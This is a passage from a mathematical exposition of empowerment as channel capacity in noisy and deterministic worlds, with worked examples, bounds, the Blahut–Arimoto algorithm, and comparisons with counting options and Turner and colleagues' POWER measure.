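Suppose four states, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring, and an agent has four actions. Action 0 leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, action 1 to state 1 or state 2, action 2 to state 2 or state 3, and action 3 to state 3 or state 0. The agent could end up in any of the four states, but no action guarantees a particular one.

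Whichever action the agent takes, the result depends on a fair coin toss, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains once the action is known. The entropy of the outcome is at most 2 bits, which it reaches if the agent picks all four actions equally often. Empowerment is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and the effective number of states is 2. These two effective states correspond to the two halves of the ring. The agent can reach one half with action 0 and the other with action 2, but it can't choose the state within that half.

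With five states and five actions of the same kind, empowerment is log₂ 5 − 1, or about 1.32 bits. The effective number of reachable states is 2.5, so this value isn't the logarithm of a whole number.

At one extreme, a lottery puts the agent in one of 100 states, and the agent's action has no effect on which one. Empowerment is therefore 0 bits, and the effective number of reachable states is 1. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible states would give 6.64 bits.

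Noise can also weaken a choice gradually. Suppose a switch has two settings and two results, and with probability p it produces the wrong result. Its empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = 1 - h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where h(p) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Empowerment is 0.92 bits if the switch fails 1% of the time, 0.53 bits if it fails 10% of the time, and 0 bits if it fails half the time. The number of possible states is 2 in all three cases. If p rises above one half, empowerment increases again. A switch that always does the opposite of its label gives the full 1 bit, because the setting still determines the result.

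Jung and colleagues mapped empowerment in a noisy version of the taxi problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to fetch a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver them to another, and 20% of the time a move goes in a random direction. For the states they plotted, three-step empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or between 4.7 and 15.6 effective states. After each delivery, the program returns the taxi to the centre and draws a new passenger at random, so one drop-off has at least a dozen possible results. A count of reachable states would include all of them, although the taxi can't choose among them.

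The effective number of outcomes can fall as the horizon grows. In Jung and colleagues' three-state example with the trap, one state has two actions whose random outcomes overlap. From that state, the effective number is 1.71 at one step, 2.17 at two and 2.02 at five. Any value above 2 means all three states are possible, but the agent never comes close to choosing freely among them.

### Upper and lower bounds

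Let K be the number of possible states and L the number of surely reachable ones. Let M be the largest number of action sequences whose outcomes cannot overlap, meaning that no final sensor state is possible under two of them. Then

$$L \;\le\; M \;\le\; 2^{\mathfrak{E}_n(r)} \;\le\; K.$$

The upper bound holds because mutual information is the entropy of the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action sequence is known. The remaining uncertainty is never negative, and the entropy of a variable with K possible values is at most log₂ K.

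For the lower bound, suppose the agent picks each of the M sequences with probability 1/M. Since their outcomes can't overlap, the final sensor state always identifies the sequence, so the mutual information equals the full uncertainty about the sequence, log₂ M. Empowerment is the maximum over all input probabilities, so it can't be smaller. M is at least L because each surely reachable state has a sequence that is certain to end there, and no two of these sequences can end in the same state.

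In another case in the table, an agent can choose any of 16 cells, but 1% of its attempts end in a pit instead. Its final location identifies the chosen cell 99% of the time and gives no information about the choice otherwise, so empowerment is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 bits.

| World | Surely reachable states (L) | Sequences that can't overlap (M) | Effective number of states | Possible states (K) | Empowerment |
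|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, two steps, no noise | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Ring of four | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Ring of five | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.32 bits |
| Lottery over 100 states | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 bits |
| Switch that fails 10% of the time | 0 | 1 | 1.44 | 2 | 0.53 bits |
| Sixteen cells and a pit | 0 | 1 | 15.6 | 17 | 3.96 bits |

Either bound can be far from the true value. The upper bound, which counts possible states, is much too high for the lottery, where chance causes all the variation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random noisy channels with five outcomes and found a mean capacity of 0.585 bits, while the logarithm of the count is 2.32 bits. The lower bound is much too low for the cells and the pit, because even a rare accident makes all the outcomes overlap if it can follow every choice.

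### When noise does no harm

Empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of possible states exactly when every possible state is surely reachable.

If every possible state is surely reachable, L equals K, so by the inequalities above empowerment equals log₂ K. Conversely, suppose that empowerment equals log₂ K, and take input probabilities that achieve it. The entropy of the outcome is at most log₂ K and the remaining uncertainty is at least zero, so the entropy must be exactly log₂ K and the remaining uncertainty exactly zero. Entropy of log₂ K means that each possible state occurs with probability 1/K, so each results from some sequence that the agent uses. Zero remaining uncertainty means that every sequence in use has a certain outcome, so each possible state is surely reachable.

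Counting reachable states can still give the correct empowerment when some outcomes are noisy. Suppose the agent on the open grid has a horizon of one step and gains a sixth action, which puts it at random in one of the five cells it can already choose. Its empowerment stays at log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because the action probabilities that maximise mutual information never use the sixth action.

If the sixth action instead throws the agent at random into one of the four cells two steps ahead, behind, left or right, the number of reachable states rises to nine. Empowerment rises only to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, rather than log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The agent can choose whether to be thrown but not where it lands, so the sixth action adds only one outcome that it can choose.

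The logarithm formula also holds if noise doesn't affect the final sensor state. For example, if wind moves the grass on the grid but the agent senses only which cell it is in, each action sequence still gives one reading.

Noise can enter between the action and the world, as on a slippery floor, or between the world and the sensor, as with a dirty lens. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, treats these as two channels in a row and proves that the capacity of the whole can't exceed the capacity of either part. Cleaning the lens therefore can't raise empowerment above the limit set by the slippery floor. The capacity of the whole can also be lower than that of both parts. If an agent can open any one of four drawers, and its sensor distinguishes four phases of the moon but not the drawers, each part has a capacity of 2 bits but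 the agent's empowerment is zero.

### Computing the value

For a noisy world, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm mentioned earlier replaces the count. It needs a table of the probabilities p(s | a, r), where a is an action sequence and s a final sensor state. Each round gives every sequence the score

$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a, r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a, r)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s \mid b, r)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes of the sequence and the average outcomes under the present probabilities. The algorithm then moves probability towards the sequences with the highest scores:

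$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,2^{d(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,2^{d(b)}}.$$

The average score, weighted by the present probabilities, is the mutual information they achieve.

For example, an agent stands at a ditch and can wait or jump. If it waits, it stays on the near side. If it jumps, it gets across half the time and otherwise lands back on the near side. We start with equal probabilities of waiting and jumping, so the agent ends up on the near side three quarters of the time and across a quarter of the time. One round gives the following values.

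| Action | Old probability | Score d | 2 to the power d | Old probability × 2 to the power d | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.500 | 0.415 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.536 |
| Jump | 0.500 | 0.208 | 1.155 | 0.577 | 0.464 |

The score for waiting is log₂ (1 / 0.75). The score for jumping is the average of log₂ (0.5 / 0.75) and log₂ (0.5 / 0.25). The new probabilities are the numbers in the fifth column, each divided by their sum, 1.244.

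This round raises the mutual information from 0.311 to 0.317 bits. Further rounds bring it closer to log₂ 1.25, or 0.322 bits, which it reaches when the agent waits 60% of the time and jumps 40%. Both scores are then 0.322, so another round would change nothing. The effective number of states is 1.25, although two are possible.

Salge et al. and Jung et al. stop the algorithm when the estimate changes by less than a chosen amount, but a small change doesn't prove that the estimate is close to the true value. A safer test is to stop when the gap between the average score and the highest score is small, because empowerment always lies between the two, as follows from the min–max formula given earlier. In the example, empowerment lies between 0.311 and 0.415 bits before the first round and between 0.317 and 0.381 bits after it. Ruiz-Serra et al. ran the algorithm to a certified gap of 10⁻⁸ nats.

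In a program, every sequence must start with a probability above zero, because the update multiplies the old probability and can't raise it from zero. The power in the update should have the same base as the logarithm. Salge and colleagues use base-2 logarithms but write the update with powers of e. The resting point is the same, since all sequences in use have equal scores there, but each step is larger than in the standard algorithm, and the usual proof of convergence doesn't cover these larger steps.

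The main difficulty is the number of action sequences a program has to track. In a deterministic world, it can merge all the sequences that reach the same state. But when outcomes are noisy, two sequences can lead to the same states with different probabilities, so the program has to keep a separate distribution for each sequence unless their distributions are identical. For continuous states, the sum in the score becomes an integral, which Jung and colleagues estimate from random samples. The computation per round and the memory then grow with the square of the number of sequences.

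### One attempt or many

In a deterministic world, an empowerment of 2 bits means that the agent can choose among four outcomes with a single action sequence, but it doesn't necessarily mean this when outcomes are noisy.

Under Shannon's coding theorem, a sender who can use the same noisy channel many times can send at any rate below its capacity, with as small a chance of error as desired, by spreading each message over a long block of uses. The switch that fails 10% of the time has a capacity of 0.53 bits per use, so a sender using very long blocks needs slightly more than 1.88 uses for each yes-or-no message.

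Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that empowerment, too, describes the limit of many repeated uses of the channel. But an agent usually leaves its starting state after acting once. To use a code, it would have to return to that state before every attempt, and the noise would have to be independent each time. Empowerment still measures how much the final sensor state reduces uncertainty about the action sequence on average, but it doesn't show that the agent can choose reliably among any particular number of outcomes.

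In *The Single-Serving Channel Capacity*, Renner, Wolf and Wullschleger ask how many bits a sender can transmit in a single use of a channel if each message may have an error probability of at most ε. To show how this differs from a long-run rate, they give an example from cryptography in which two people share a random value that an eavesdropper learns with probability one half. The standard formula gives a positive rate of secret bits over many repetitions, but a single run gives no dependable secret because the eavesdropper may know the whole value.

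Their answer has the same form as the ordinary capacity, but different entropies:

$$C^{\varepsilon} \approx \max_{p(x)} \left[ H^{\varepsilon}_{\min}(X) - H^{\varepsilon}_{\max}(X|Y) \right].$$

Without the ε, the min-entropy H_min is the negative logarithm of the largest probability, and the max-entropy H_max is the logarithm of the number of values with nonzero probability. The conditional max-entropy uses the output that leaves the most inputs possible. The ε allows the calculation to ignore events with a small total probability. When there is only one attempt, the calculation therefore involves counting again, but it counts the inputs that the receiver still can't rule out.

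For the switch that fails 10% of the time, the single-use capacity is 1 bit if the tolerated error is at least 10% but less than 50%, and 0 bits if it is below 10%. For the 16 cells and the pit, the capacity is 0 bits if no error is tolerated and 4 bits if the tolerated error is 1%. *One-Shot Capacity of Discrete Channels* (2010) examines channels like this, where every input can produce the same output. These channels can't carry any message with certainty, but they can carry a significant number of bits in a single use if a small error is tolerated.

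With a tolerance of zero, the single-use capacity is log₂ M, the lower bound from the chain of inequalities. In 1956 Shannon studied how much a sender can transmit without error over many uses, and called the best rate per use the *zero-error capacity*. It can be higher than log₂ M. On the ring of five, at most two actions have outcomes that don't overlap, which gives 1 bit. But if the agent can use the ring twice, starting afresh each time, it can choose among five pairs of actions: 0 and 0, 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 3 and 1, and 4 and 3. Any two of these pairs have non-overlapping outcomes in at least one of the two uses, so the agent's choice can always be identified from the two results. This gives ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits per use. In 1979 László Lovász proved that longer sequences of actions can't do better. The ordinary capacity, which allows a vanishing chance of error, is 1.32 bits.

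In a deterministic world, the ordinary capacity, the zero-error capacity and the error-free capacity of a single use all equal the logarithm of the number of reachable states. With noise, these capacities can differ, so a researcher has to choose the one that fits the question.

### An unknown starting state

A deterministic world can behave like a noisy one if the agent doesn't know where it starts, as in the earlier example of the lamp with a single button. Suppose two rooms each have a lever and a lamp. In the first, pushing the lever up turns the lamp on and pulling it down turns the lamp off. In the second, the controls are reversed. The agent senses only the lamp.

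As with the button, empowerment is 1 bit if the agent knows which room it is in, and 0 bits if it doesn't know and both rooms are equally likely. Capdepuy describes the same example as an XOR gate, a logic circuit whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The agent sets one input, and the state of the environment sets the other.

Between these extremes, the calculation is the same as for the faulty switch. If the agent has a 90% chance of being in the first room, the lever has a 10% chance of doing the opposite of what it does there, and empowerment is 0.53 bits. The formula is the same whether the 10% comes from a faulty mechanism or from the agent's incomplete knowledge.

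When an agent doesn't know its current state, the number of states it might reach can go up while its empowerment goes down. Capdepuy considers an agent in a corridor of three cells that can move left, move right or stay. If the agent knows it is at one end, it can reach two cells in one step and has 1 bit of empowerment. If it is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, it might end up in any of the three cells, but its empowerment is lower.

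| Action | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Stay | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Move right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each action leads to two of the three cells with equal probability, so this is the ring example with three states. Empowerment is log₂ 3 − 1, or 0.58 bits. The number of possible cells has risen from two to three, so a program that counted them would report 1.58 bits, more than the agent's empowerment when it knows where it is.

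In a corridor of two cells, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit whether or not it knows its position, because moving left always ends in the left cell and moving right always ends in the right one. The agent can reach both possible states with certainty, as the exact condition requires.

Partial knowledge gives values in between. Salge and colleagues use the term *context* for what the agent knows about its situation, for example that it is somewhere in the north of a maze. They state that

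$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R),$$

where the three quantities are the empowerment without any knowledge of the state, the average with the context K (here not the number of possible states), and the average with the exact state R. A context can be much smaller than a full description of the world and still give the highest value. If the two rooms also differ in their wallpaper, furniture and view, the agent still needs only one bit, which room has the reversed lever.

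Klyubin and colleagues point out that a real agent can learn about the present state only from its history of actions and sensor readings. The number of possible histories grows quickly, so they propose searching for a small automaton, a machine with a few internal states, that updates itself after each action and reading. They judge the automaton by how much knowing its internal state raises empowerment, which the agent can calculate without access to anything outside itself.

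### Reacting to chance

The agent may know its starting state exactly and still be unable to predict the situation it will face later. Suppose it starts in a corridor and the first step takes it into one of the two rooms with equal probability. The agent sees which room it has entered, then moves the lever at the second step. Its final sensor reading shows only the lamp.

Under the open-loop definition, the agent must set the lever before it knows which room it is in. Either choice turns the lamp on half the time, so empowerment is 0 bits. If the second action can depend on what the agent has seen, the agent can follow the rule "up in the first room, down in the second", which always turns the lamp on, or the opposite rule, which always turns it off. The agent can therefore reach either final state with certainty, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

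To calculate closed-loop empowerment over the final state, one can treat each complete rule as a single input and apply the same formulas as before. The number of rules grows quickly. With five actions and ten possible readings after the first step, there are 25 two-step action sequences but almost 49 million two-step rules (5 × 5¹⁰).

The result also depends on what counts as the output. If the output includes the sensor readings after both the first and last steps, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment even without feedback, because the lever setting can be worked out from the recorded room and the lamp's state together. The agent can't choose in advance whether the lamp will be on, but its lever setting determines which lamp state goes with which room.

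When actions can depend on earlier readings, ordinary mutual information between the actions and the whole series of readings can be misleading. An agent that always follows the rule for turning the lamp on moves the lever up in the first room and down in the second. Its second action therefore shares 1 bit of information with the first sensor reading. But this information flows from the room to the action, and the agent does not affect which room it enters.

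Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy proposed using *directed information* for closed-loop empowerment. This is a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use it:

$$I(A^n \to S^n \mid r) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A^t; S_t \mid S^{t-1}, r).$$

Here Aᵗ is the first t actions and Sᵗ⁻¹ is the sensor readings before step t. At each step, the formula measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the new reading, beyond what the earlier readings do. For the agent that always turns the lamp on, both terms are zero. If the agent instead picks at random between the rule for "on" and the rule for "off", the second term is 1 bit. Closed-loop empowerment over the series of readings is the largest directed information that any way of reacting can achieve.

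### A test for whether a count is good enough

Even when outcomes are noisy, researchers can sometimes count reachable states instead of calculating the full channel capacity. The following steps show when a count is enough, provided the researcher wants to measure an average over outcomes.

1. Fix what the agent knows at the start and what its final sensor reading reports. If each action sequence leads to only one final reading, the count is exact.
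2. Otherwise, count the possible states and the surely reachable ones. If the agent can react along the way, use rules instead of action sequences. Empowerment lies between the logarithms of the two counts. If 50 states are surely reachable and 52 are possible, it is between 5.64 and 5.70 bits.
3. If small failures leave few states or none surely reachable, count the states that the agent can reach with a chance of failure of at most ε, where ε is below one half. If there are N of them and N is at least 2, then

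$$\mathfrak{E} \ge \log_2 N - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (N-1).$$

4. Compare the resulting ranges for the starting states of interest. If the ranges don't overlap, the ranking is certain. If they do, compute the capacity.

The inequality in the third step follows from Fano's inequality, which limits the remaining uncertainty about the agent's choice when guesses based on the outcome are rarely wrong. Suppose an agent can aim for any of 13 cells, misses at most 1% of the time, and always ends up in one of the 13. Its empowerment is between 3.58 and 3.70 bits, so it must exceed the empowerment of a starting state with nine possible outcomes, which is at most 3.17 bits. If the agent can miss up to 10% of the time, the lower limit falls to 2.87 bits and the ranges overlap.

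## What the equality shows about counting options

Counting reachable states raises questions about value, such as whether every state should count the same, whether the count or its logarithm is the better number, and whether two nearly identical states are really two options. Because the count is a special case of channel capacity, some of these questions can be answered mathematically, but whoever uses the measure must decide the others.

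### Why every state counts the same

In the proof, empowerment reaches log₂ K when each of the K reachable states has probability 1/K. Losing any one state therefore lowers empowerment by the same amount. On the open grid with two steps, losing one of the 13 reachable cells lowers it from 3.70 to 3.58 bits, whether that cell contains food or is empty.

The equal probabilities come from the maximisation, not from an assumption that the agent is equally likely to reach every state or that all the states are equally good.

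A small change to the formula shows what equal weighting leaves out. Suppose each state s has a bonus u(s), measured in bits, and the agent maximises entropy plus the average bonus. The result is

$$\max_{p}\sum_s p(s)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(s)} + u(s)\right] = \log_2 \sum_s 2^{u(s)}.$$

Without bonuses, every term in the last sum is 1 and the result is log₂ K. A state with a bonus of 2 bits counts as much as four ordinary states. Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, derive a more general formula for agents that seek both reward and empowerment. It reduces to such a weighted count for a single deterministic step in which every action leads to a different state. The weights come from the reward, which someone has to supply because the channel contains no information about which states are worth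 reaching.

### Logarithm or raw count

The number of reachable states and its logarithm always rank individual states in the same order, because the logarithm increases with the number. Their rankings can differ when an agent compares gambles or adds up values over time.

| What the agent gets | Reachable states | Count | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain state | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| An even chance of two states | 1 or 16 | 8.5 on average | 2 on average |
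| Two states, one after the other | 5, then 5 | 10 in total | 4.64 in total |
| Two states, one after the other | 1, then 16 | 17 in total | 4 in total |

For noisy worlds, Salge and colleagues describe a simple rule of choosing the action with the highest average empowerment over the states it may lead to. An agent that follows this rule takes the certain five states, while an agent that maximises the average count takes the gamble. The gamble has the same average empowerment as a certain four states, because going from 1 state to 4 adds as many bits as going from 4 to 16.

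The equality doesn't justify this caution about gambles. Salge and colleagues warn that empowerment is "not a utility function in the strict sense of utility theory". A utility function in that sense assigns numbers to outcomes so that their averages match an agent's choices between gambles. Empowerment uses a logarithm because it measures information, so averaging it to evaluate gambles is an additional decision.

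Averaging also assumes that the agent will know which state it has reached before it acts again. Salge and colleagues point out that the average empowerment of the next states can differ from the empowerment of the averaged dynamics. In the earlier example of two rooms with opposite levers, the average empowerment is 1 bit, while the empowerment of the averaged dynamics is 0 bits.

An agent that maximises empowerment summed over time takes the route with five options and then five, rather than the route with one and then 16. Its total of 4.64 bits is the base-2 logarithm of 5 × 5 = 25, the number of ways to make both choices, provided the second five options are available whatever the agent chose first. The other route offers 1 × 16 = 16 ways, or 4 bits. It has more options in total, 17 against 10, but that sum ignores how the options combine.

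Giving less weight to the future can change these preferences. If the second state's value is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, the agent that adds up bits still prefers 5 and 5 to 1 and 16. The agent that adds up counts switches to 5 and 5 if γ is below 4/11. If the order is 16 and then 1, even the agent that adds up bits prefers that sequence to 5 and 5 when γ is below about 0.72.

Leibfried and colleagues add up one-step information in this way, with a discount for later steps. In their version, the same choices produce the information and determine where the agent goes next. In a deterministic world with no reward and no discount, the largest total over T steps, V_T, satisfies

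$$V_T(r) = \log_2 \sum_{s} 2^{V_{T-1}(s)}, \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

where the sum runs over the states reachable from r in one step. This means that 2 to the power V_T is the number of different T-step paths, so the accumulated value is again the logarithm of a count, but of sensor trajectories instead of end states.

Leibfried and colleagues mapped the discounted sum of one-step empowerment values across a small grid with two rooms. The sums were high in the middle of the rooms and in the doorway between them, and low near walls, in a dead end and at the goal, where the run ended. They conclude that adding up one-step values preserves the original idea of empowerment without planning whole action sequences.

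An agent that looks only at the next state's empowerment can behave differently from one that adds up empowerment over successive states. Given a choice between 5 options followed by 5 and 4 options followed by 16, the first agent chooses the first pair and the second agent chooses the second. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* makes a similar distinction for agents that try to visit as many different sequences of actions and states as possible. These agents maximise the sum of their step-by-step entropies, and the paper suggests that looking ahead in this way explains why they can seem to pursue goals although they have none.

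The same arithmetic applies when the two values belong to two people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes AI systems that manage human power, which it measures in its own way. It acknowledges that maximising total power can shift power between people or between times, and leaves open whether this is undesirable. If we measure in bits, giving two people 5 options each yields a higher total (about 4.64 bits) than giving one person 1 option and the other 16 (4 bits). But giving them 1 and 32 yields 5 bits, so a total of logarithms can still favour a division that leaves one person with no choice.

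### When bits can be added

The best argument for the logarithm is that it makes empowerment add across independent systems. If an agent can set a slider to any of three positions and, independently, a dial to any of four, it can reach 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. Because the counts multiply, their logarithms add, giving 1.58 + 2 = 3.58 bits. Apart from the choice of unit, the logarithm is the only measure that rises with the count and adds in this way. In a related result for agents that try to occupy many paths, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets four conditions it describes as intuitive.

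The capacities of noisy channels also add if the channels are separate. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe two senders, each with its own channel, and one receiver who sees both outputs. Each sender can reach the full capacity of its own channel and no more. An agent that operates two separate systems at every step is in the same position, except that it controls both channels.

If the agent can operate only one system at a time, the sum of the systems' separate empowerments is too high. Suppose it controls two trolleys on separate tracks, and each trolley can move one place left or right, or stay. In two steps, either trolley alone can reach five positions, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits.

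| What the agent can operate in two steps | Reachable arrangements | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Both trolleys at every step | 25 | 4.64 bits |
| One trolley at each step, with switching | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| The same trolley at both steps | 9 | 3.17 bits |

Only the first row equals 2.32 + 2.32. In the second, a step spent moving one trolley can't be used to move the other, so the agent can't move both to the ends of their ranges. This is equivalent to the open grid, with one trolley's position as the agent's column and the other's as its row. In the third row, the counts nearly add up, giving 5 + 5 minus 1 because both counts include the starting arrangement.

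Sharing a limited supply of energy also makes the systems depend on each other. In the method for continuous worlds described earlier, which Salge and colleagues also use, the agent divides a total power P among independent directions, each with a strength σ:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\;\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma_i P_i).$$

The bits from separate directions add up, but the directions share the total power P, so which of two states has higher empowerment can depend on P. Suppose one state has a single direction of strength 4, and another has two directions of strength 2. With P = 0.5, the first state has 0.79 bits and the second 0.58. With P = 10, the first has 2.68 bits and the second 3.46.

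Salge and colleagues observed such a reversal in a simulated pendulum whose controller chose the motor's push based on the empowerment of the next state. With a weak motor, the pendulum swung up and balanced upright. In some settings with a stronger motor, a new region of high empowerment appeared around the lower resting position, and the pendulum stayed there. They interpret this to mean that a strong agent can reach everything relevant without first getting into a good position.

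### Similar options

Two neighbouring cells add as much to the count as two cells at opposite ends of a maze. Economists found the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set out three conditions for comparing sets of options:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because they offer no choice.
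- Having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that meets these conditions is by the number of options, and called this principle "naive". The third condition prevents the ranking from taking similarity into account. Let A and B be neighbouring cells and Z a distant one. By the first condition, A alone offers as much freedom as Z alone. By the third, adding B to both keeps them equal, so A and B together offer as much freedom as Z and B, although A is close to B and Z is far from it. Anyone who thinks that B adds more to Z than to A has to reject the third condition.

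Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, propose a way to recognise similar options without measuring distance. They call it *strategic affinity*: two action sequences are similar if they leave the agent with many of the same later options. After each n-step sequence, their program tries every possible continuation of m steps, gives each the same weight, and records where the agent ends up:

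$$p(s_{n+m}\mid a^n) = \frac{1}{|A|^m}\sum_{b^m} p(s_{n+m}\mid a^n, b^m).$$

For example, suppose three sequences take an agent to positions 0, 1 and 10 on an endless line, and it can then move left, wait or move right once. From 0 it can reach −1, 0 and 1, and from 1 it can reach 0, 1 and 2, so two of the three positions are the same. From 10 it can reach 9, 10 and 11, none of which it can reach from 0 or 1. The first two sequences are therefore similar, and the third is different.

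The program then sorts the sequences into a fixed number of groups and keeps one from each, as in the "impoverished" method, but it groups them by these later states and keeps the sequence with the highest forecast empowerment. In an empty grid, grouping by end state alone gave arbitrary groups whenever there were fewer groups than end states, because nothing showed which states were close together. Noise helps because it makes the outcomes of similar sequences overlap, but strategic affinity produced groups of nearby cells even without noise.

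Anthony and colleagues tested the method in rooms modelled on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, but removed the game's goals. In one room, a box blocked a doorway, and the program had to choose two of the 256 four-step sequences. When it looked three steps further ahead, 95.3% of its choices over 1,000 runs had one of two main types of result. In about half of these, the player pushed the box to the left or right of the door, and in the rest, into the doorway. The program treated left and right as a single strategy for clearing the way.

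When the program looked five steps further ahead, it usually left the box in front of the door. The player could reach 38 states from below the untouched box, compared with 31 after clearing the door, because it could still push the box left or right. The program still grouped the sequences that cleared the door together, but it chose between sequences using a count that included in full the states made reachable by having both pushes available.

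A harder puzzle had three boxes, and the player could easily trap any of them for good. Of about 268 million 14-step sequences, only 13 recovered a box as fully as possible. The program kept four sequences per run. Over 100 runs, it found a full recovery for the three boxes in 81%, 43% and 69% of runs, and for all three in 35%. The 268 million sequences led to 229 different states, so four states chosen at random would include any particular one in only 1.7% of runs. The method finds unusual and varied options, but the test doesn't show how much the grouping and the forecast each contribute.

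Anthony and colleagues' test based on Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player, shows the value of looking beyond the first horizon. Without the extra m steps, the player didn't try to avoid the ghosts, and a larger n didn't help. With even one extra step, it survived longer. It also often kept one ghost directly behind it, which made that ghost predictable and gave the player the permanent option of being caught on purpose, an option that counts as much as any other. The test provides no evidence about similarity because it used only one group, so there was nothing to separate.

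Strategic affinity therefore helps an agent choose a varied shortlist, but it doesn't correct the empowerment value. One could correct the value by calculating the capacity from the first n actions to the state after m more random actions. With one further step, the effective number of options would be 2.26 instead of 3 for positions 0, 1 and 10, and would stay at 3 for positions 0, 10 and 20.

This correction would depend heavily on m. In a small room where the agent can wait, a long enough series of random moves makes the final state almost independent of the first choice, so the effective number falls towards 1. The correction would also account for only one kind of similarity, which is shared later states. Two identical drinks machines in buildings a long way apart lead to different later positions, although most people would say that the second machine adds little.

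### When a count measures choice

The equality justifies treating the number of counted states as the number of options only if the agent can choose each state. In a noisy world, this means the agent must be able to reach each one with certainty, not just with some probability. The states may still be similar, useless or unpleasant.

Anthony and colleagues ran an experiment that shows why this condition matters. A player stood on a wall between two rooms and could drop into either, but couldn't climb back. They compared their program with one that maximised *mobility*, here the number of states the player could reach afterwards. In half the runs, they changed the effects of the four movement actions in the eastern room. Each action still had a definite effect within a run, so the player could move around as much as before, but it couldn't know in advance what each action would do.

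The program based on empowerment always chose the western room. The one based on mobility still entered the eastern room in about a quarter of runs, down from about a third before the change. The player had the same number of places to go in both rooms, but it could plan where to go only in the western room.

### Measuring options without preferences

People can often tell that an option is worth having before they know what they will use it for. In an example from Salge and colleagues, owning a corkscrew seems better than not owning one, even to someone with no wine to open. They argue that people judge this by how prepared they would be, without working through every future in which the corkscrew might matter. Klyubin and colleagues similarly suggest that a measure that doesn't depend on the task could guide an organism until it develops more specific drives.

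A measure that ignores preferences also can't rise just because someone's wishes have changed. If a prisoner stops wanting to leave, the share of her wishes she can fulfil may go up, but the number of places she can reach stays the same because the door is still locked.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that such a measure can work in games because the rules already contain part of the goal. A Pac-Man player who has been caught can no longer affect anything, so keeping options open requires staying alive. They also suspect that in games people enjoy, the available moves fit the game's structure well. If so, good results in these games don't show that the measure would work equally well in a world whose actions lack this fit.

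Counting options can rank a trivial choice above an important one. A prisoner who may paint her cell in any of 50 shades of grey has 5.64 bits of empowerment from that choice, compared with 1 bit from a choice between staying and walking free. A defender of counting could reply that the sensor is too fine and should report only whether she is inside or outside. The shades would then count as one outcome, and the ranking would match most people's judgement. But choosing that sensor means deciding that freedom matters and shades of grey don't, so the measure would then depend on preferences. A separate objection is that a state with many options may be far from what an agent wants.

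## Whether more reachable states means more power to attain goals

An agent's power, in one common sense, is its ability to achieve a range of goals. Whether a larger count of reachable states gives more power in this sense can be tested in a deterministic world where the reward depends only on the agent's state after n steps. Starting at x is at least as good as starting at y for every such reward exactly when the reachable set of x contains the reachable set of y. The agent at x can then achieve any result available from y. Without containment, some state is reachable from y but not from x, and an agent rewarded only for that state does better starting at y.

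Being able to reach more states doesn't always make an agent better able to attain a particular goal. In the seven-cell corridor with two steps, an agent can reach cells 2 to 6 from cell 4, but only cells 1 to 3 from cell 1. Cell 4 therefore has higher empowerment, but an agent that must be in cell 1 after two steps is better off starting in cell 1 than in cell 4.

The count does rank starting states correctly if each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, so that no state is expected to be better than another. The average reward of the best reachable state then depends only on the number of reachable states and rises with it. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of K states is worth K/(K + 1) on average, which is 0.83 for the five cells and 0.75 for the three.

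### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extend this average to the agent's whole future. They call their measure POWER:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

R gives each state a reward, and V* is the largest total reward that any policy can collect starting from s when each further step counts γ times as much as the one before. The researcher chooses the distribution of reward functions to average over. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives its current state's reward whatever it does. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

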